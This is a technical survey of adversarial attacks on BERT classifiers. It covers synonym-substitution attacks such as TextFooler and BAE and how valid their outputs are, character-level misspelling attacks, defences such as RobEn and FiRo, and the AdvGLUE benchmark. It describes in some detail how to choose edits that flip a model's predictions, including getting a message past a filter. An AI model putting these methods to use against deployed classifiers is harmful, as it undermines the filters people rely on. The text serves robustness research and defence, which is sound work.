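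When Li and colleagues used BERT-Attack to alter the first sentence of each matched MNLI pair, BERT's accuracy fell to 11.9%. The attack changed 7.9% of the words and used 44 queries. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 25.3% and changed 26.5% of the words. The first sentences are longer than the second, averaging 21 words, which gives a masked language model more context.

BAE uses seven datasets, none of which are in GLUE. Among them, Amazon contains product reviews, MPQA short expressions of opinion, and Subj subjective and objective sentences, while TREC contains questions to be classified by type. The next table gives BERT's accuracy before and after each attack.

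| Dataset | Clean (%) | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-I | BAE-R/I | BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.0 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Yelp | 95.0 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| IMDB | 85.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 16.0 |
| MR | 85.3 | 30.7 | 44.1 | 32.1 | 20.3 | 19.2 |
| MPQA | 90.7 | 36.2 | 43.9 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Subj | 97.0 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
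| TREC | 97.6 | 42.8 | 37.2 | 32.2 | 23.6 | 20.2 |

When limited to substitutions, BAE did less damage than TextFooler on six of the seven datasets. Its advantage came from insertions. The Amazon, Yelp and IMDB test sets here hold 100 sentences each, so each sentence accounts for one percentage point. The Yelp and IMDB rows are not comparable with those in the previous table, which uses full reviews.

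Garg and Ramakrishnan give no query counts, and they plot the share of changed words without listing averages. On TREC, they found their classifiers fairly robust until the attack could change more than 20% of the words. The effect levelled off when the attack could change 40% to 50% of the words, which is three or four words in these short questions.

Both tables include TextFooler, which reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 11.5% in one study and 30.7% in the other. Each group fine-tuned its own models, and the two may have set the similarity check differently.

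### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

All of these percentages rest on the assumption that the original label is still correct for the altered text. In each of the three papers, human readers evaluated a sample.

Jin and colleagues found that readers gave the altered and original texts the same label in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. The MR texts were altered to attack an older kind of network, not BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested attacks on BERT, asking readers to label the sentiment of original and altered texts from three datasets. Readers correctly labeled 90% to 96% of the original texts, 84% to 85% of those altered by BAE-R and 79% to 83% of those altered by TextFooler. Li and colleagues found that readers' accuracy, judged by the original labels, fell from 91% to 85% on IMDB and from 90% to 70% on MNLI, the only GLUE task in these reader tests.

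Word substitutions are more likely to change the correct label in inference than in sentiment analysis. A film review usually contains several clues to its sentiment, and a clumsy synonym leaves most of them in place, but inference can depend on a single word. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a kid in a red hat who is running. "A kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not, although "girl" is a close neighbour of "kid".

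MRPC should be at least as sensitive, since a substitution that shifts the meaning of one sentence in a pair can change whether the two are paraphrases. In QNLI, replacing a word in the sentence can remove the answer to the question.

Morris and colleagues applied a stricter standard. They argued that people will call two long sentences "similar" when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the sense. So they asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of 4. TextFooler's outputs averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in 50% of TextFooler's outputs than in the corresponding originals. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered MR sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

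Low scores for meaning are compatible with high agreement on sentiment labels, because a test of meaning rejects some altered sentences that keep their original sentiment. For example, "a grating, emaciated flick" became "a grates, lanky flick", which is odd but still sounds like a complaint. Other substitutions do change the sentiment, as when TextFooler turned "A riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which few readers would call positive.

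### The estimate of 96% to 99%

Hauser and colleagues make the strongest case against these attacks. They ran four of them against BERT-base, using 1,000 examples from AG News and 1,000 Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. The fourth, PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency), takes its candidate substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

Hauser and colleagues then collected 100 substitutions per attack and showed each one to five crowdworkers, highlighted in an 11-word window of text. The workers rated how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers counted a substitution as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). The success rates below are given for AG News first, then Yelp.

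| Attack | Attack success rate (%) | Average rating (1–7) | Ratings above 5 (%) | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 / 90.5 | 3.47 | 24 | About 4% |
| PWWS | 65.0 / 92.2 | 2.70 | 13 | Slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4 / 93.5 | 2.55 | 7 | Under 2% |
| BAE | 14.3 / 31.5 | 1.85 | 3 | About 1% |

The last column is a calculation, since the workers never judged a complete altered text. An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every change is valid. Let q be the share of valid substitutions and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change i words. If the substitutions in a text are independent of one another,

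P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ.

With TextFooler's q of 0.24, an attack is valid 24% of the time if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two and 1.4% if it changes three. TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG News text, so nearly all the valid attacks must come from the few texts where one or two changes were enough. Subtracting the small shares of valid attacks from 100% gives the figure of 96% to 99%.

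Independence is a strong assumption, but Hauser and colleagues think it makes their estimate too favorable to the attacks, for two reasons. Three of the four attacks choose the most similar word at the final step, so the earlier substitutions are worse than average, and the product of unequal probabilities is smaller than the product with each replaced by their mean. Several small shifts in meaning also add up, which makes readers less likely to accept the text.

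However, good synonyms may be easier to find for some texts than for others. Suppose that 48% of substitutions are valid in half the texts and none are valid in the other half. The average is still 24%, but two-word attacks would be valid 11.5% of the time, twice the earlier figure. The sample is also small, so the estimate of 24 valid substitutions out of 100 has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

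Neither dataset is in GLUE, and the result depends on sentence length. TextFooler changes about three words in an average MR sentence of 20 words, so at the same q between 1% and 2% of such attacks would be valid. The share would be considerably higher for sentences that need only one change. The calculation supports the view that most TextFooler outputs for SST-2 alter the meaning, but it gives no exact percentage. Because it concerns meaning, it does not contradict the finding that readers mostly keep the sentiment label. The human checks on Adversarial GLUE also rejected most of the generated examples.

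### Where the bad substitutes come from

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the problem to the lists of candidate replacement words. They used WordNet to classify how each new word relates to the one it replaced. Their count of these relations for TextFooler against a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 is the most direct evidence on a GLUE task.

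| Relation of the new word to the old one | Substitutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense used in the sentence | 34 | 0.9% |
| Synonym in some other sense | 118 | 3.3% |
| Another form of the same word | 206 | 5.7% |
| Antonym | 0 | 0% |
| None of these | 3,241 | 90.1% |

Chiang and Lee accept only the first row as valid, which is 34 of the 3,599 substitutions. In their view, a synonym in the wrong sense changes the meaning, and another form of the same word is usually ungrammatical.

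PWWS takes its candidate words from WordNet but ignores which sense a word has in the sentence, so its substitutions often change the meaning. In its attacks on AG News, 75.4% of the substitutions matched the wrong sense and 20.2% the right one. In one headline about a company, "Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became the nonsensical "profits yield to bailiwick Peptides", even though each new word is a synonym of the original in some sense.

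WordNet is a strict test of whether a substitution is valid, though. In TextFooler's attacks on BERT for AG News, the first three rows of the same classification total only 9%, whereas Hauser and colleagues' crowdworkers accepted 24% of TextFooler's substitutions on AG News and Yelp. Even allowing for the small sample, people must accept many pairs that WordNet does not link. Chiang and Lee did not have readers judge the "none of these" group. The SST-2 count is therefore good evidence that few substitutions are dictionary synonyms, but weaker evidence that 99% are invalid.

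Antonyms are a particular danger in word substitution, especially for sentiment. Word vectors are trained on the contexts in which words appear, and "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts, such as before "film" or after "the food was", so ordinary training puts such opposites close together. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which are further adjusted to pull known synonyms together and push known antonyms apart. A masked language model has a similar weakness, since its training rewards any word that fits the gap. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may well suggest "bad" as a replacement for "good" in "the food was good".

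Chiang and Lee generated 30 candidate substitutes for each word that TextFooler had changed in AG News and counted the antonyms. The neighbours from counter-fitted vectors included none. BERT's candidates included an average of 0.06 antonyms per list when the original word was masked and 0.09 when it was visible. Chiang and Lee attribute masking to BERT-Attack and the visible word to BAE, the reverse of what the two original papers describe. The counts include only antonyms listed in WordNet, so they probably miss looser reversals such as "riveting" and "baffling".

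Antonyms are only a small share of the unsuitable candidates. With counter-fitted vectors, a list of 30 candidates held on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and more than 27 words with no listed relation to the original. BERT's lists were slightly worse. An attack therefore has few true synonyms to choose from, and it selects candidates by how much they damage the prediction.

### Why the filters let them through

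The similarity checks are supposed to remove bad candidates. Chiang and Lee tested whether a threshold on word similarity could separate synonyms in the right sense from other kinds of word. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. The score was 0.98 for antonyms, as expected of vectors built to keep opposites apart, but only 0.63 for synonyms in the wrong sense. It was 0.43 for other forms of the same word, so raising the threshold favours swaps like "vote" for "voted" over real synonyms.

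Sentence similarity scores also fail to detect changes in meaning reliably. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per text and found that antonyms lowered the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity score about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, the score stayed near 0.80, while attacks typically use a threshold of around 0.85 or lower. The encoder scores two texts as similar if they share most of their words, even when the remaining words change the meaning.

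After each substitution, TextFooler also compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so a series of small changes can each pass the similarity check while the final text ends up far from the original. Much of TextFooler's reported success depended on this choice. When Hauser and colleagues always compared with the original text at the same thresholds, the attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

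Morris and colleagues had already tried stricter thresholds. They used human ratings to choose minimum similarities of 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added LanguageTool to reject substitutions that introduced grammatical errors. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses the same search as TextFooler.

| Dataset | Meaning rating (1–5), TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler (%) | Attack success, TFAdjusted (%) |
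|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1 | 14.8 |

For a model with 86% clean accuracy on MR, an attack success rate of 10.6% leaves an after-attack accuracy of about 77%, compared with about 12% under the original attack. The word-similarity threshold accounted for most of the drop in attack success. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two checks, the success rate on MNLI rose to 82.7%. Removing only the sentence check gave a rate of 44.4%, and removing only the grammar check gave 15.4%.

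The grammar check is somewhat suspect. Morris and colleagues report that none of TFAdjusted's outputs contained new errors, but they counted errors with LanguageTool, the same program that had filtered the outputs. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News texts in which LanguageTool found no mistakes and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. In TFAdjusted's attacks on AG News, 43% of the substitutions were other forms of the same word, and only 4% were synonyms in the right sense. The strict thresholds had pushed the attack towards a kind of error that LanguageTool often missed.

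### The attacks that remain

A success rate of 5% to 15% is still well above zero, and some of the surviving examples are hard to dismiss. For example, TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films" in the MR sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive. The new sentence is slightly odd but still clearly negative, so it meets the definition of an adversarial example.

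Grammatical errors do not disqualify an adversarial example if only the label matters. A sender trying to get a message past a filter may not care that a verb has the wrong ending. Morris and colleagues accept that the appropriate rules depend on the situation, and that some attackers need to follow fewer of them.

Their thresholds may also be too strict. Hauser and colleagues object that a cut-off based on average ratings rejects many lower-similarity substitutions that people would accept. They tried several intermediate settings, always comparing with the original text. With minimum similarities of 0.80 for words and 0.90 for sentences, TextFooler succeeded on 7.5% of AG News texts and 11.1% of Yelp reviews. Lowering the word minimum to 0.70 raised these figures to 11.6% and 25.2%.

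These rates only approximate the share of valid attacks. They miss some valid attacks because the filters discard some good substitutes and greedy search overlooks some successful combinations. They can also include invalid ones, since an average rating of about 4 still allows for individual examples that change the meaning. The results support a success rate in the low tens of percent or below for near-synonyms on these datasets, far below the 85% to 95% in the original papers. They also show that some of BERT's failures are on text that makes sense.

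Hauser and colleagues found that the model fails partly because the replacement words are rare in its fine-tuning data and often more typical of other labels. In the AG News training data, the words that TextFooler removed had a median of 736 occurrences, and the words it inserted had a median of 18. For BAE, the medians were 617 and 4. The original word had its highest relative frequency in texts of the correct class 67% of the time, compared with 25% for TextFooler's replacement.

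They therefore tried showing the model such words during fine-tuning. For each batch of training texts, their data augmentation uses gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most, leaving out stop words. It replaces them with neighbours above a similarity threshold and adds the altered copies to the batch. Because attacks tend to use distant neighbours, it picks a replacement v for the word w with probability

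p(v) = (1 − cos(w, v)) / Σᵤ (1 − cos(w, u)),

where the sum runs over all the permitted neighbours u. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.5 is thus five times as likely to be chosen as one with a similarity of 0.9. The method never runs an attack, which keeps it much cheaper than adversarial training.

A second step, post-processing, works on the trained classifier. It makes eight copies of each text, replaces a random 40% of the words that aren't stop words in each copy with neighbours, and adds up the model's scores across the copies. An attack depends on particular words in particular places, and the random replacements often remove them.

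| Model | AG News: clean accuracy (%) | AG News: TextFooler success (%) | Yelp: clean accuracy (%) | Yelp: TextFooler success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 85.0 | 97.3 | 90.5 |
| With data augmentation | 94.8 | 52.4 | 97.1 | 29.8 |
| With augmentation and post-processing | 93.8 | 3.9 | 96.6 | 4.4 |

The augmentation result is better supported than the post-processing result, because the attack ran against the augmented model itself. For the last row, Hauser and colleagues took the examples that had fooled the augmented model and checked how many still worked after post-processing. A real black-box attacker would query the complete system and search for substitutions that still fool it despite the random replacements. Hauser and colleagues expected this to remain difficult but did not test it.

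## Misspellings and character edits

Unlike near-synonyms, which often change a sentence's meaning, misspellings usually preserve it because readers can recover the intended word. For example, "beuatiful" in a film review is still praise. Recovering the word is harder for BERT because one wrong letter can change the tokens it receives.

### How one letter breaks up a word

*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the source of SST-2. A review says that a subject "should inspire reaction in its audience". If "inspire" is misspelled as "inspird", WordPiece splits it into "ins", "##pi" and "##rd", and BERT looks up three vectors that have little to do with the word's meaning. Other misspellings do less harm. "Robustness" splits into "robust" and "##ness", and the misspelling "robustnesss" only adds "##s".

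A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary and replaces any other word with a single "unknown" token. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) point out in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that this leaves an attacker with few options. For example, if the first and last letters of "beautiful" stay fixed, dropping a letter gives 7 different strings, swapping two neighbouring letters gives 6, and adding a lower-case letter gives 201. None of these 214 strings is an English word, so a word-level model receives the "unknown" token for all of them, and the attacker can only erase the word. BERT receives a different token sequence for each string, which gives the attacker 214 chances to find a harmful one.

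### One or two chosen edits

Pruthi and colleagues allowed four edits: swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with a neighbour on the keyboard. The attack leaves the first and last letters of a word unchanged, since people can read words with jumbled interiors, and skips stop words and words of fewer than four letters. For one edit, it tries every possibility until the prediction changes, so its result is the true worst case under these rules. For two, it keeps the single edit that most reduces the model's confidence and then tries every edit to the remaining words. This greedy search may miss some successful pairs.

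The table gives BERT's accuracy on SST, which was 90.3% before the attack. This is lower than the usual SST-2 score because Pruthi and colleagues trained on whole sentences only, while the GLUE training set also contains labelled phrases.

| Permitted edits | Accuracy after one edit (%) | Accuracy after two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 64.1 | 47.4 |
| Drop | 59.2 | 39.9 |
| Keyboard error | 54.3 | 34.9 |
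| Add | 46.2 | 26.4 |
| Any of the four | 45.8 | 24.6 |

One edit chosen by the attacker therefore turned 49% of BERT's correct predictions into errors. The same attack succeeded 26% of the time against a small recurrent network that reads whole words, lowering its accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6%. That network was less accurate than BERT before the attack but 13 points more accurate after it. BERT differs from it in many ways, but Pruthi and colleagues also tested a recurrent network that reads letters. The attack succeeded 54% of the time against that network, lowering its accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6%. This fits the explanation that an attacker benefits when edits produce more distinct inputs to the model. The ranking of the edits fits it too, since additions offer the most variants and lowered accuracy the most.

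Training on misspellings barely helped. Pruthi and colleagues tried adversarial training, which repeatedly adds examples that fool the current model to its training data. Accuracy under one swap rose only from 64.1% to 69.2%. When the attacker could use any of the four edits, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.0% for one edit and fell from 24.6% to 20.2% for two. Adding randomly misspelled copies of the training data instead lowered accuracy under the same attacks to 41.0% for one edit and 15.8% for two. The models learned the misspellings in their training data but did not generalise to new words.

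Pruthi and colleagues attacked 200 development pairs from MRPC. One edit per pair lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 60.0%, below the majority-class score of 68%, and two edits lowered it to 31.0%. The accuracies after the edits have a margin of error of about seven points either way. Two edits lowered accuracy about as much as the random character changes that Neerudu and colleagues spread over both sentences.

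These attacks also preserve the label far better than most word substitutions. Of 50 misspelled reviews that had fooled the model, 48 still matched their sentiment label, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. Character edits are riskier in inference tasks, because changing one letter can produce a different real word. *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) gives the contradictory pair "Tom testified against John" and "Tom refused to turn on his friend". Changing the second "Tom" to "Tim" removes the contradiction, so a model that changes its answer may well be right.

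*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, a query-based character-level attack. Against BERT on SST-2, its success rate was 4.84 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method, and its altered sentences scored 8 points higher on similarity to the originals.

### Typing errors that people make

Sun and colleagues tested how BERT copes with typos that people might plausibly make: neighbouring keys pressed by mistake, missing or repeated letters, swapped letters, spellings based on sound and misspellings from a list of common ones. They used gradients to rank words by their influence on the prediction, then put typos into the most influential words, the least influential words or random words. BERT's accuracy on SST without typos was 92.9%.

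| Typos allowed per sentence | Most influential words (%) | Least influential words (%) | Random words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 90.4 | 80.6 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 87.2 | 60.8 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 83.9 | 39.3 |

Another table in the same paper gives 70.3% for one typo in an influential word. By either figure, one such typo did more damage than ten in uninfluential words, so the choice of word matters more than the number of typos. The first column levels off because the method keeps choosing influential words it has already misspelled.

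These typos look like ones people make, but the procedure selects them for their effect on the model. It tries several typos for each word and stops as soon as one changes the prediction. This explains why ten typos in random words reduced accuracy to 39.3%, below the about 50% that a classifier would get on unreadable text. Random damage alone would be unlikely to reduce it that far.

In *Adv-BERT*, hitting a neighbouring key was the most harmful kind of error, and inserting a character was the mildest. Pruthi and colleagues found insertions the most harmful, but their attacker could insert any character at any inner position and had hundreds of attempts. The insertions in *Adv-BERT* imitate slips such as "applee", which often leave most of the original tokens intact. The two results are compatible because an average insertion can be mild even though the worst one is severe.

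Sun and colleagues also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos in 100 sentences. With one typo per sentence, the readers noticed an average of 15.9 typos in influential words and 19.8 in uninfluential ones. They readily noticed "ut's" for "it's", a typo that left BERT's prediction unchanged. With up to five typos per sentence, the averages were 18.8 and 41.3, but this comparison is less fair because the attack stops once it succeeds, so the sentences with typos in influential words probably contained fewer of them.

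Sentiment classification may be an easy case. Sun and colleagues put a single typo into a random word of each question in SQuAD, the question-answering dataset from which GLUE's creators built QNLI. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 80.4% to 35.6%. SQuAD requires the model to locate the answer, which is harder than QNLI's yes-or-no decision, so these figures do not apply directly to QNLI.

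In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of simulated typing errors that were not selected to make the models fail. They fine-tuned each model on 24,000 clean SST-2 examples and tested it on text with these errors at four rates. PIXEL, the third model in the table, reads text as an image and so needs no tokeniser.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | 5% typos | 10% typos | 20% typos | 40% typos |
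|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| RoBERTa | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| PIXEL | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |

BERT lost 2.4 points at the lowest typo rate, and even at the highest its accuracy stayed far above the 45.8% that Pruthi and colleagues found after one adversarially chosen edit. A classifier that handles users' ordinary typos well can still be easy to fool with deliberate edits.

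### How much tokenisation explains

At a 40% typo rate, BERT's input sequences were about 30% longer than on clean text because WordPiece split so many words into pieces. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that, at the same rate of corruption, replacing characters disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as deleting words. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) also cites evidence that misspellings hurt BERT more than adding or removing whole words.

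Tao and colleagues then tested whether a model that doesn't split words into fragments would be more robust. They gave the same further training to BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and CANINE, an encoder that reads single characters. They then tested all four on STS-B, a GLUE task in which models score how similar two sentences are. When 10% of the characters were randomly replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text and the other three kept 49% to 55%. When 10% of the words were missing instead, all four kept 85% to 90%.

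CANINE's result seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which the letter-reading network was the easiest to fool. The likely reason is the difference between random errors and errors chosen by an attacker. A model that reads letters can use the undamaged ones to cope with an average typo, but every misspelling also gives it a different input, so an attacker has more options to try. The two models also differ in size and pretraining, so this comparison cannot confirm that explanation.

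Fragmentation explains only part of BERT's losses. RoBERTa also splits words into fragments, yet at the highest typo rate it lost 7.8 points on SST-2 while BERT lost 18.8. The gap was smaller on MNLI, where RoBERTa lost 16.0 points and BERT lost 18.1. Pretraining or tokeniser design must account for some of the difference. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokeniser affects language models, found that tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to one-character errors than those that use smaller units. Typos still lower the accuracy of much larger models, though less in natural language inference than in multi-step reasoning, according to *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025).

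### A word recogniser in front of BERT

Retraining did so little that Pruthi and colleagues put a separate network in front of BERT to restore the intended words. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. A recurrent network reads these representations in both directions and predicts the correct word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

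The network answers "unknown" for words outside its vocabulary, and the system then needs a fallback. Pruthi and colleagues tried three: passing the word to BERT as typed, replacing it with the neutral word "a", and consulting a second recogniser that they had trained on a larger set of film reviews. The second recogniser gave the fewest wrong words, but the neutral word usually gave the best protection. To explain this they defined sensitivity, which measures how many different inputs an attacker can still produce after the correction step:

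S = average over sentences of [number of distinct values among V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ))] / n.

Here s′₁ to s′ₙ are the misspelled versions of a sentence, W is the recogniser, and V converts its output into the classifier's input. Suppose a word has ten misspellings, and the recogniser restores seven and outputs "unknown" for three. If the neutral word "a" replaces those three, BERT receives two different inputs and the sensitivity is 2/10 = 0.2. If they pass through as typed, BERT receives four different inputs and the sensitivity is 0.4. Without a recogniser, all ten inputs differ and the sensitivity is 1.

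The table shows how this worked on SST when the attacker could use any of the four edits. After the Deadline is an existing spelling corrector.

| Defence | Wrong words (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | After one edit (%) | After two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| After the Deadline | 11.2 | – | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, pass through | 10.2 | 30.3 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
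| Recogniser, second recogniser | 6.9 | 14.7 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Replacing unknown words with a neutral word lowered clean accuracy by two points on SST and by five on MRPC, where it overwrote correctly spelled names. But MRPC accuracy stayed at 82.5% after one edit and after two. Passing unknown words through unchanged did not lower accuracy on clean MRPC pairs, and accuracy was 84.5% after one edit and 81.5% after two.

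Pruthi and colleagues define robustness as accuracy against the worst permitted edit to the input of the whole system, so knowing about the recogniser would not help an attacker limited to a single edit of these kinds. This reasoning does not cover an attacker who misspells more words.

### Robust Encodings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker make one edit to every word, again leaving the first and last letters alone. Even "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 misspelled versions. This wider attack reduced the average accuracy of the word recogniser, with the neutral word as its fallback, from 78.2% to 35.3% over six GLUE tasks.

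RobEn defends against misspellings without restoring the intended word. It starts from 100,000 common words and groups those that could be mistaken for each other. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut" through one edit. RobEn replaces every word with the most common member of its group, and gives a misspelling the same replacement as the most common word it could have come from. It replaces anything else with BERT's mask token. Developers then fine-tune BERT on text processed in the same way.

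The simplest version puts all words linked by a chain of shared misspellings into one group. This makes the output very stable, but words such as "at" and "about" become indistinguishable even though they share no misspelling. A second version starts with every word on its own and merges groups only while that improves a weighted sum of two scores:

Φ = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability.

Fidelity is high when common words keep separate codes, and stability is high when a word's misspellings map to few different codes. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3, the value that gave the highest accuracy under attack on SST-2 development data.

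For most sentences, all the misspelled versions map to only a few encodings. On SST-2, 66% of examples have exactly one. Jones and colleagues could therefore run BERT on every encoding and compute the exact worst-case accuracy, counting the very few sentences with more than 10,000 encodings as failures. For the other systems they had to use a limited search, which can only overestimate robustness. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack. The average also covers QQP, MNLI and RTE. Jones and colleagues left out CoLA because its score is a correlation, not an average over individual examples.

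| System | SST-2 | MRPC | QNLI | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8 / 8.7 | 87.7 / 10.0 | 88.6 / 0.7 | 86.2 / 6.6 |
| BERT trained with random typos | 92.2 / 17.1 | 84.3 / 1.0 | 87.4 / 10.7 | 83.1 / 12.2 |
| Word recogniser | 89.6 / 53.2 | 80.9 / 30.1 | 80.5 / 32.3 | 78.2 / 35.3 |
| RobEn, chained groups | 80.6 / 80.1 | 79.9 / 79.4 | 73.3 / 70.5 | 72.7 / 70.0 |
| RobEn, weighted groups | 83.1 / 80.7 | 83.8 / 80.9 | 76.6 / 71.9 | 76.1 / 71.3 |

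The better version of RobEn lowers clean accuracy by 10.1 points on average, with drops ranging from 3.9 points on MRPC to 15.5 on MNLI. This is a poor tradeoff for a service that rarely faces attacks, since BERT would make nearly twice as many errors on ordinary text.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every group, because Jones and colleagues checked all the permitted misspellings. It does not extend to edits outside the rules, such as changing a first letter or making two edits to one word, but developers can build groups for other rules. When the attacker may only rearrange a word's inner letters, in any order, BERT's average accuracy falls from 86.2% to 15.7%. With groups made for that attack, accuracy is 81.4% whether or not the attack is used.

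### FiRo

Nguyen and Chen designed FiRo to lose less of the original text. In their example sentence about a television host's heart attack, RobEn changes "host" to "heart" and "minor" to "mother", and a version of the word recogniser replaces the host's name with "unknown" tokens.

FiRo also represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an average of the inner ones. It then mixes in the two neighbouring words. If hᵢ is the vector of word i, the new vector is

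αhᵢ + ½(1 − α)(hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ₊₁),

where training sets α. Only the immediate neighbours count, so one misspelling cannot disturb the correction of words elsewhere in the sentence. FiRo compares the result with the vectors of known words one edit away from the typed word, and outputs the best match. For "fim", the candidates include "film" and "firm", and the neighbouring words help decide between them. There are fewer than 100 candidates for any word, although the full vocabulary has 100,000. Few candidates leave the attacker few outcomes to aim for, and a large vocabulary means that FiRo rarely has to give up on an unusual word.

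In tests with random misspellings, FiRo's output matched the original words 91% of the time, compared with 68% for RobEn. This gap exaggerates RobEn's disadvantage, because BERT can learn RobEn's replacements during fine-tuning. But FiRo's higher match rate explains why it reduces clean accuracy only slightly and works with a BERT classifier already fine-tuned on ordinary text.

Nguyen and Chen attacked both defences on the same six GLUE tasks, with up to seven misspelled words per text. When they built the misspellings against undefended BERT, FiRo did better than RobEn at every level of noise. They then let the attack query BERT and the defence together, which they call a white-box attack, though it needs only the system's outputs. FiRo still did better with up to five misspelled words when BERT had been fine-tuned on ordinary text, and with up to three when both systems had been fine-tuned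 on cleaned text. RobEn did better above those limits. FiRo's choice of word depends on context, which gives a persistent attacker more to manipulate.

FiRo correctly fixed 46% of 53,154 English typos that programmers had made in public code repositories, and 51% of the corrections it made were right. The word recogniser scored about 30% on both measures when it left unknown words unchanged. Many real misspellings are more than one edit from the intended word, and FiRo cannot handle deliberate respellings such as "gr8" for "great".

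## The Adversarial GLUE benchmark

Datasets, edits and checks vary across the attack studies described so far, which makes their results hard to compare. Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) tests every model on the same adversarial examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues drew these from 14 attack methods and covered five GLUE tasks: SST-2, QNLI, QQP, RTE and MNLI. They left out CoLA because it had no well-defined automatic attacks, and MRPC without giving a reason. The nearest substitute for MRPC is QQP, the question-matching task.

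Adversarial GLUE is built from the GLUE development sets, using all of SST-2 and RTE and a sample of 1,000 examples from each of the larger sets. The final test set has 4,978 examples, including 1,420 for SST-2 and 968 for QNLI. Its labels are secret, so developers upload a model and receive its scores. Another 738 examples form a public development set.

Five of the methods alter words. TextFooler and BERT-Attack substitute near-synonyms. TextBugger makes typos, for example by inserting a space into a word or replacing a letter with a similar-looking digit. SememePSO takes its substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings, and searches among them using particle swarm optimisation. CompAttack is a white-box method that combines typos with several kinds of substitution.

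### Sentence-level and human-written examples

Three methods rewrite a sentence's structure. SCPN is a neural network trained to paraphrase a sentence to fit a given syntactic template, and AdvGLUE uses its ten most common templates. T3 is a white-box attack that shifts the vector representing a whole sentence and generates a new sentence from the result. AdvFever applies 23 hand-written rewriting rules. In an invented QNLI example, a paraphrase might turn "When did the third Digimon series begin?" into "The third Digimon series began when?" The answer is the same, so the label should not change.

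Real outputs are often clumsier. For example, AdvFever rewrote the SST-2 sentence "I'll bet the video game is a lot more fun than the film" to begin "There exists a lot more fun than the film", and the rest of the rewritten sentence makes little sense.

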